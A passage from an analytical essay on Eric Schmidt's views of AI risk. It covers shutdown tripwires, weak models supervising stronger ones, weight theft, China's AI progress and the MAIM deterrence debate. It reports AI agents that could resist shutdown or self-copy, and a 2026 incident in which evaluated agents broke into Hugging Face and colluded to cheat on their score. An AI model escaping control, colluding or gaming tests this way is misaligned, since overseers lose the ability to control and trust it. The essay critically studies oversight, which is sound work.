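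Schmidt was more cautious on ABC in December 2024, saying that once a system can improve itself, "we need to seriously think about unplugging it" (Confino, 2024, *Ex–Google CEO Eric Schmidt warns that when AI starts to self-improve*). The Communications of the ACM headline, *Former Google CEO Warns We Need to Pull the Plug on AI*, made this sound like a firm instruction.

In the TED conversation, recorded on 11 April 2025 according to *The AI Revolution Is Underhyped* (2025), Schmidt said that the correct response to agents with a private language was to "unplug you". He then spoke more loosely, describing uncontrolled self-improvement, access to weapons and self-copying as points where the industry would want to unplug a system "metaphorically". Cutting the power is quick but crude, and a metaphorical unplugging could instead mean pausing a training run, removing internet access or withdrawing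 a product from customers. Schmidt has not said which response fits which warning sign, so an operator has little guidance on what to do when one appears.

In June 2025, Schmidt told Diamandis about tripwires that "we're watching". In March 2026, he spoke to him of lines that people must not cross, and gave harm to children as an example.

In September 2026, Dnevnik.ba's *Bivši šef Google* (2026) presented Schmidt's 2024 advice as if it were new, alongside that month's warnings from AI researchers.

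### Resistance and supervision

George Stephanopoulos, who interviewed Schmidt for ABC, asked whether such a system could counter an attempt to unplug it. Schmidt replied that "in theory, we better have somebody with the hand on the plug", according to Futurism. This reply gives a reason to have somebody ready to act, but doesn't explain why the system would be unable to stop them. In Schmidt's own hospital story, a computer secures its power supply.

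Shutdown would probably have worked on the leading models of early 2026. That February and March, METR assessed the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. According to URIBurner's summary, *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, METR found that agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them very robust against people actively trying to shut them down. The finding does not cover later, stronger models, and it holds only if people notice the problem and respond.

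Schmidt expects AI to do much of the monitoring. In Noema he said that a newly trained model may have learned something no human tester would think to ask about, and that some of what it has learned will appear only with the right prompts. He concluded that only AI could check AI thoroughly.

This raises the problem of supervising a model that is smarter than its supervisor. One of the hosts of episode 183 asked whether enough models were being built to watch the others. Schmidt compared this to a professor watching a student who is smarter than the professor. He said it appeared that a weaker model could follow what a stronger one was doing and so control it, and that companies were working on this.

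The hope is reasonable for conspicuous misbehaviour. A weak model could notice a strong one connecting to a server it has no reason to use. Supervision is much harder when the danger lies in reasoning that the weaker model can't follow. Even when the weaker model detects a problem, someone still has to act on the warning. Schmidt cited no particular experiment, so his remark is best read as an informed impression of work in progress.

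### Who decides, and who would comply

Schmidt does not want people like himself to decide alone when to stop an AI system. He told ABC that government has a role, and credited Kissinger with the view that technologists should not be the only ones deciding. In Noema he proposed private companies as verifiers, because they can hire the right experts. At Harvard he said that most people in the industry who had thought about AI self-improvement expected "a very serious regulatory response" once it began.

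None of this settles who would have the authority to act in the first hours after an alarm. In practice, it would probably be the company running the system. Schmidt told Diamandis in June 2025 that the US government was focused on economic opportunity and growth rather than these dangers.

That company would have a strong reason to hesitate. At TED, interviewer Bilawal Sidhu asked Schmidt about AI researcher Yoshua Bengio's proposal that laboratories halt work on AI that can act on its own. Schmidt called Bengio's concerns legitimate, but said that stopping "in a globally competitive market doesn't really work", and asked for guardrails instead.

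Schmidt's objection also applies to his own proposal. If he is right about learning loops, a company that shut down its best system could permanently lose the race. A tripwire is a smaller demand than Bengio's, because a company only has to stop one system after something alarming has happened. But the systems most likely to set off an alarm are also the most valuable. In Noema, Schmidt put some trust in shareholders and the threat of lawsuits to keep Western companies careful. Those pressures may help prevent obvious harm to customers, but they are less likely to make a company give up its lead because of a warning sign that hasn't hurt anyone.

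In September 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI both called for slower AI development, Berkowitz reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (2026). According to Gardels, Anthropic's Amodei wanted antitrust exemptions so that American companies could slow down together, and a limit on the pause so that Chinese models would not gain an advantage. Nvidia's chief executive opposed any slowdown and advised developers to "run as fast as you can", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). Amodei's conditions suggest that companies would more readily follow a shared rule than stop alone. Schmidt has not proposed such a rule for his tripwires, and in March 2026 he said that no government or single company could stop AI's progress.

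### Copied weights

Blundin raised a more basic objection in episode 183. He said that only training a model requires a large data centre, so blowing one up, as a SWAT team does in the film version, would not necessarily end the danger. A developer may use 10²⁶ or 10²⁸ calculations to create a model, but the finished weights can run on four or eight specialised chips in a box that fits on a table. Anyone who steals the weights has an equally intelligent system, and might make it more capable by finding a way to run it faster.

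Schmidt had just mentioned a cluster of 200,000 chips in Memphis. If one copy of an AI system needs eight chips, that cluster could run 25,000 copies. Destroying the building would therefore achieve little if a single copy had reached an eight-chip computer elsewhere.

He largely conceded the point. Even if the world had only about ten of the largest models, he said, their developers would produce smaller versions that were nearly as intelligent. There might eventually be millions or billions of these, including some on phones. He called this the proliferation problem and doubted that the technology would stay in ten places.

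Unplugging an AI system works only while the system is in one place, so it depends on the owner keeping the weights secure. Unauthorised copying is therefore the most urgent of Schmidt's tripwires to detect. A person can also defeat the plan by stealing or publishing the weights, even if the AI does not misbehave.

### A Chernobyl-like event

Schmidt told Diamandis in June 2025 that any of the tripwires could be the start of a "mini Chernobyl event", a limited AI disaster that would push governments to act. The comparison has some historical support, since the Soviet reactor exploded in April 1986 and by that September governments had adopted a treaty on notifying one another of nuclear accidents.

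When Diamandis raised the idea again at the March 2026 summit, Schmidt stood by it but said he was predicting such an event, not endorsing it, according to The Singju Post. He meant a biological or nuclear attack that AI helped bring about, and he hoped it would be small. He predicted that the leaders of the United States, China and other countries would then meet and accept that they shared this danger despite their rivalry. He expected this to happen but did not know when. Blundin also doubted that governments would act without a shock, and said that Congress spent far less than 1% of its time discussing AI.

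If the prediction is right and governments respond only to deaths, they will not act on the tripwires, which are meant to give a warning before anyone gets hurt. The first disaster may also be large, and the reaction to it may not be sensible. Chernobyl also helped turn Italy against nuclear power, and the country closed its reactors within a few years.

A milder test came in July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a hacking evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI, found that agents in separate test environments had worked together to cheat. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reported the finding in August. The agents' behavior came close to triggering Schmidt's tripwires for escaping control and pursuing unassigned goals, although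 they seem to have been trying to improve their score rather than escape.

Schmidt does not appear to have commented on the incident. In March he had told the summit that he worried about unpredictable effects when agents work together, especially agents from different companies. In this incident, agents from a single company produced such effects. Gardels argued that the world now had to decide whether to pull the plug. He linked the incident to self-improvement without human guidance, but the agents had cheated on a test, which did not make them more intelligent.

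METR proposed that companies log such incidents and investigate the most serious, ideally with independent researchers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The investigators would ask what motives drove the behaviour and how training produced them. Schmidt's plan lacks this step, so a company that unplugs a system could train the same fault into the next one.

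The incident also counts somewhat against Schmidt's prediction that only a tragedy will wake people up. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September, he cited agents that had joined forces on their own and carried out hacking attacks, according to Dnevnik.ba. He made this appeal without a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, though one executive's appeal is far less than the international agreement Schmidt imagines.

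## China, deterrence and the spread of powerful models

Schmidt doubts that anyone will halt AI development in a competitive world, and he talks about China more than any other competitor. His opinion of Chinese AI rose sharply between 2024 and 2026. He wants to manage the rivalry through deterrence, with each country able to sabotage the other's attempt to dominate AI. That requires powerful AI to stay in a few places that governments can find, but Chinese companies now publish models that come close to the best American ones.

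### How far behind China is

In 2024 Schmidt said China was two years behind the United States in AI. "I was clearly wrong," he told Diamandis in episode 183 of Moonshots, published in July 2025. He had changed his mind because of the Chinese company DeepSeek. By his account, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the top of the rankings, and a week later DeepSeek released a model that was slightly better. DeepSeek trained it on hardware already in China, which he said included Huawei's Ascend chips and some pilfered chips. American companies complained that DeepSeek had cheated by distillation, which means asking a stronger model thousands of questions and training on its answers.

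In March 2026 Schmidt described China as a competitor, "not enemy", according to The Singju Post. He was most worried about robots. They use the same kinds of motors as electric cars, an industry that China dominates, and he expected China to win the market for cheap robots, though not necessarily for expensive or industrial ones. He also thought Chinese developers had been clever to build strong open-weight models despite American limits on chips. He saw the two countries' aims diverging, with American companies concentrating on superintelligence and Chinese companies on surrounding their customers with AI that runs on nearby devices.

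Later measurements support his correction. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculates how long open-weight models took to match earlier scores by closed ones. On 3 December 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, about an eighth of Schmidt's two years. Amazon's Ergo, an American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. According to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026), the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave the model 55 points when it appeared in October, against 58 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 53 for GPT-6 Astra. Kimi K3.1 Pro cost half as much to use as Opus 5.5.

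Other measures show a wider gap. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed by four months on average since January 2026. An earlier analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, put the gap at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Private tests may be the better guide, since developers can't prepare for questions they haven't seen. All these figures compare released models, so an American laboratory with a stronger unreleased model could be further ahead. But even ten months is less than half of Schmidt's original estimate.

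It is unclear how much of China's progress comes from distillation. By October 2026, American security agencies, Anthropic and OpenAI had all publicly complained about it or announced countermeasures, according to a Chinese commentary by 佘 (2026), *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*. Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi and is unrelated to Diamandis's podcast, attributed the gains in its earlier K3 model to original design changes. 佘 added that K3.1 Pro improved even after American companies had strengthened their defences. This is some evidence that the progress doesn't depend on distillation, but a company can invent a new design and also train on a rival's answers, including answers it collected earlier. If Chinese developers depend on distillation, they can follow the leaders closely but will find it hard to overtake them.

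### Keeping track of chips

Schmidt said in 2025 that American export controls had slowed China but it had found ways around them. Chinese companies seemed able to get many of the banned chips, and new methods that keep updating a model after its main training appeared to work on less powerful chips. China also has the electricity that America lacks. "If they get the chips, it's going to be one heck of a race," he told Diamandis.

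Schmidt and his co-authors want the US government to adopt rules that ensure it knows where all the chips are. He said that because a chip is a computer, it would be easy to add a cryptographic feature that reports "here I am, and this is what I'm doing."

The first half of that message is much easier to provide than the second. A location report could expose a chip that a dealer had sold to one country and smuggled into another. It would not cover chips already in use without the feature, or Huawei's chips, which China is unlikely to equip with a device that reports their location to the US government.

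It would also miss a Chinese company that rents American chips over the internet, because the chips would correctly report that they were in a permitted country. Schmidt, who generally supported the planned Arab data centres, touched on this problem in 2025 when he wondered what would happen if somebody misused them to train models. Under a US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies need licences for their advanced chips, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Enforcing the rule depends on knowing who a data centre's customers are. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out before the rule, so its 93-day lag doesn't show whether the rule will work.

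### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Schmidt explained his plan for deterrence by casting Diamandis as the United States and himself as China. Diamandis is ahead and at some point does something that threatens China's sovereignty. "I would be highly tempted to do a cyber attack to slow you down," Schmidt said. If Diamandis can do the same to him, both have a reason to be careful. Schmidt called this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side attacks because the other could still destroy it in return.

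The full proposal appears in *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. *Superintelligence Strategy* defines superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, a lower standard than the one Schmidt uses with Diamandis. A country that alone had such AI might quickly invent weapons that no rival could resist, so the three expect its rivals to act before it develops superintelligence.

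The rivals would escalate in steps. They might start by secretly corrupting a training run, move on to open cyberattacks, then bomb data centres and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Each step gives the other side a chance to back down. To make this less dangerous, the strategy calls for countries to discuss what would provoke an attack, allow inspections and build data centres away from cities. It also advises against protecting AI projects so heavily that rivals can no longer reach them.

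In Schmidt's explanation to Diamandis, countries hold back because they fear retaliation. But his co-author Hendrycks, writing with Khoja in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), said that "MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation." In their account, a country attacks a rival's project because the project is a threat, and the prospect of losing it deters the rival. They compared this with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

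The main objection from Mazarr, a political scientist at the research organisation RAND, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* is that MAIM is closer to a policy of preventive strikes than to the nuclear stand-off. He argues that nuclear peace held because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM makes the threat to strike first a permanent policy. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics should judge MAIM on the features of AI rather than by nuclear standards. That is reasonable, but it also means that the long record of nuclear peace is not evidence that MAIM would work.

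### What MAIM assumes

MAIM requires each country to see roughly how far the other has got. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold disputes that they can. Chips and data centres are relatively easy to count, but DeepSeek's success in January 2025 came partly from better algorithms, and it surprised senior American officials. A spy agency could miss such a breakthrough. It could also mistake a large purchase of chips for a bid for superintelligence when the buyer only wanted to offer cloud computing, and so provoke an attack on a harmless project.

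Schmidt's own mistake about China illustrates the danger, since he had better access to the industry than almost anyone and still misjudged the gap by a year or more. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that MAIM would encourage inspections. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that favours halting the development of superintelligence, points out in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that the argument about inspections is circular. A country is supposed to win inspections by threatening to attack when its rival crosses a line, but it needs the inspections to know whether the rival has crossed it.

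The attacks also have to work. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) was RAND's first assessment of the proposal. Mazarr has since restated one of its objections, that without nuclear weapons neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory. MIRI thinks sabotage would only cause delay, because developers can restart a damaged training run from a saved copy. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In the war games that MIRI describes, the two countries sabotaged each other repeatedly and both kept developing AI.

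Hendrycks and Khoja are more optimistic about sabotage. They argue that data centres are too large and hot to hide underground easily, that most laboratories have lax security, that the supply chain for the best chips is fragile, and that delay can be enough. The last point is more plausible when the race is close. If sabotage delayed the leader by four months, a rival 93 days behind would move about a month ahead. But the former leader would then have the same reason to attack, so a close race could produce constant sabotage instead of restraint.

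Rehman and colleagues also argued that a country that obeys the threat gives up its programme, and one that defies it loses the programme to an attack. If the two outcomes are about equally bad, the country might as well keep racing and hope to succeed. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that defiance is worse, because the country must spend heavily on protection and its rivals can escalate. But if defiance is worse because rivals would attack things other than AI, deterrence relies on the threat of a wider war, which MIRI considers much more likely to get out of control.

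The two countries would also need to know which actions would provoke an attack. One of the hosts asked Schmidt whether a certain amount of computing power would cross the line, and he said only that it was something that "affects my sovereignty." Hendrycks and Khoja give a more specific example, a large fleet of AIs that designs the next generation of AI without human help. MIRI thinks this line comes too late and is too easy to approach in small steps, none of which would justify an attack. Those steps had begun by 2026, with AI doing part of the research at leading companies while people chose the goals. MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, and accept that some of AI's benefits would arrive later.

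Hendrycks and Khoja respond that a warning can work without being exact. The United States has never specified which cyberattacks would bring a nuclear response, yet nobody has brought down the American power grid with a cyberattack. But a laboratory automating its research one task at a time is harder to notice than an attack that causes a national blackout.

Schmidt's last assumption, which he called debatable, was that everyone would reach superintelligence at roughly the same time. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, think that if the race stays this close, nobody may gain a large enough lead to dominate, and a country that falls behind could steal the leader's model. Neither side would then have much reason to risk a war. Hendrycks and Khoja counter that self-improvement could turn a short lead into a decisive one. They quote Sam Altman on the possibility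 of doing a decade's research in a year. At that speed, a 93-day lead would equal about two and a half years of ordinary progress.

The case for MAIM therefore depends heavily on the San Francisco consensus, and especially on very rapid self-improvement. Schmidt himself expects superintelligence to arrive later than the consensus does. Mazarr expects it to come in a thousand small steps, faster in some fields than in others, with no moment when one country could seize control. He adds that, according to most reports, Chinese experts also see the competition as gradual. If he is right, MAIM would introduce a risk of war to prevent a seizure of control that would not have happened anyway.

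Mazarr would instead have both governments promise not to attack each other's AI projects, stay roughly level in AI and prepare their societies to withstand AI-assisted attacks. Frelinger and Mueller, also at RAND, make a similar case for resilience in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026). These proposals are safer than MAIM if progress is gradual, but they offer less protection if one country pulls far ahead within months, because promises between rivals would be least reliable then.

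### Two futures

Schmidt described two worlds to Diamandis, using numbers he said he had made up. The first has ten leading models, five in the United States, three in China and two elsewhere. Each runs in a data centre that uses several gigawatts, and governments have in effect nationalised them all. He compared these sites to a place he had visited where the United States keeps plutonium, a base inside another base with "even more machine guns". He thought this world would "absolutely" be stable, because everyone would know where the data centres were and one president could call another to negotiate.

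In the second scenario, equally capable models run on small servers everywhere. "We have no control regime for that," Schmidt said, naming terrorists and North Korea as dangers. Diamandis shares the fear of terrorists. Deterrence requires an opponent that has something to lose and whose location is known, and a small group with a stolen or downloaded model may not meet either condition.

Even the first world is less stable than Schmidt suggested. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects become very resistant to cyberattack and sabotage, rivals will be able to threaten them only with missiles. Some protection is compatible with MAIM, since guards with machine guns would keep out thieves without stopping a missile. Computer security is harder to reconcile with it, because the defences that stop terrorists from stealing a model's weights would also hinder the quiet cyberattacks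 on the lower rungs of the escalation ladder. Schmidt wants the data centres to be secure against criminals but vulnerable to China, and he did not tell Diamandis how to achieve both.

Events in 2026 moved towards the second world. Anyone with suitable hardware can now run a model about three months behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an October 2026 test of another open-weight model, GLM 5.3. The model took security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users, and turned them into working attacks on six releases for about $1,000 each. The test shows that some attacks have become cheap for people with no access to a leading laboratory, but not that a terrorist could make a biological weapon with an open model.

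### Open weights and start-ups

Schmidt nevertheless told Diamandis that he was in favour of open source, because open competition tends to let people "run ahead". He also expected countries outside the West to choose open models because they look cheaper. If the best ones are Chinese, those countries will build on Chinese technology, and America will lose its leadership in open source. On the other hand, an American company that spends $50 billion on a data centre has to earn the money back, which is difficult if it gives the product away. (Schmidt's stake in Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, gives him a financial interest in this question too.)

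Schmidt's two positions are consistent for models that are useful but not very dangerous. They conflict when the same model can help both a start-up and a terrorist, because publishing its weights makes them available to both. Hendrycks and colleagues draw a red line on open weights, but Schmidt described the problem to Diamandis without saying where he would draw one.

One of the hosts presented an opposing argument, which he attributed to the investor Marc Andreessen. According to the host, Biden administration officials had told Andreessen that they would manage the risks by keeping powerful AI within three or four large companies and regulating those. Andreessen had replied that the US would certainly lose to China this way, because important inventions come from start-ups that nobody anticipated. The host asked how start-ups could use the best technology without it spreading to every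 country.

Schmidt said nobody knew. He described the Biden administration's approach of regulating only models, open or closed, whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations. President Trump had since dropped it. Such a threshold partly addresses Andreessen's objection, because most start-ups can't afford to train a model that large, so the rules wouldn't apply to them. But it would still restrict a start-up building on a very large open model. Distillation also undermines the threshold, since a developer can train a small model on a large one's answers and stay below the limit while keeping much of the large model's ability.

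### Winning the race

Schmidt told the March 2026 summit that he wanted to "win the AI race" and that America should do "whatever it takes". He praised the government for making it easier to build power plants and data centres, and asked for more high-skilled immigration. He also wanted American AI to reflect values such as freedom of speech. He insisted that the country could do all this without slowing down.

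This is hard to reconcile with MAIM, under which a country close to winning outright invites an attack. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, concludes by shifting the goal from winning the race to deterrence. *Against racing to AGI* treats MAIM as an alternative to racing because mutual deterrence slows both sides. If Schmidt's plan worked, American companies would have to hold back from fully automated AI research, which the San Francisco consensus regards as the fastest route to superintelligence.

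The two goals are compatible if winning means selling more robots, attracting better scientists and having the most popular models. China can lose that kind of race without fearing for its survival, and *Superintelligence Strategy* includes competitiveness among its aims. Schmidt may mean this kind of winning, judging by his distinction between a competitor and an enemy and his admiration for Kissinger. Kissinger thought the United States "shouldn't poke the bear" and started unofficial talks with China, including one that Schmidt takes part in. But Schmidt has not told Diamandis which parts of the race America should not insist on winning.

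Wildeford and Delaney write that a government wanting to keep the option of a decisive victory might protect its AI projects against attack, conceal their progress and promise massive retaliation for any sabotage. They call this "a risky strategy", but say it is not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear agreements. It is a more literal reading of "whatever it takes", and it would remove the visibility and vulnerability that Schmidt's own plan depends on.
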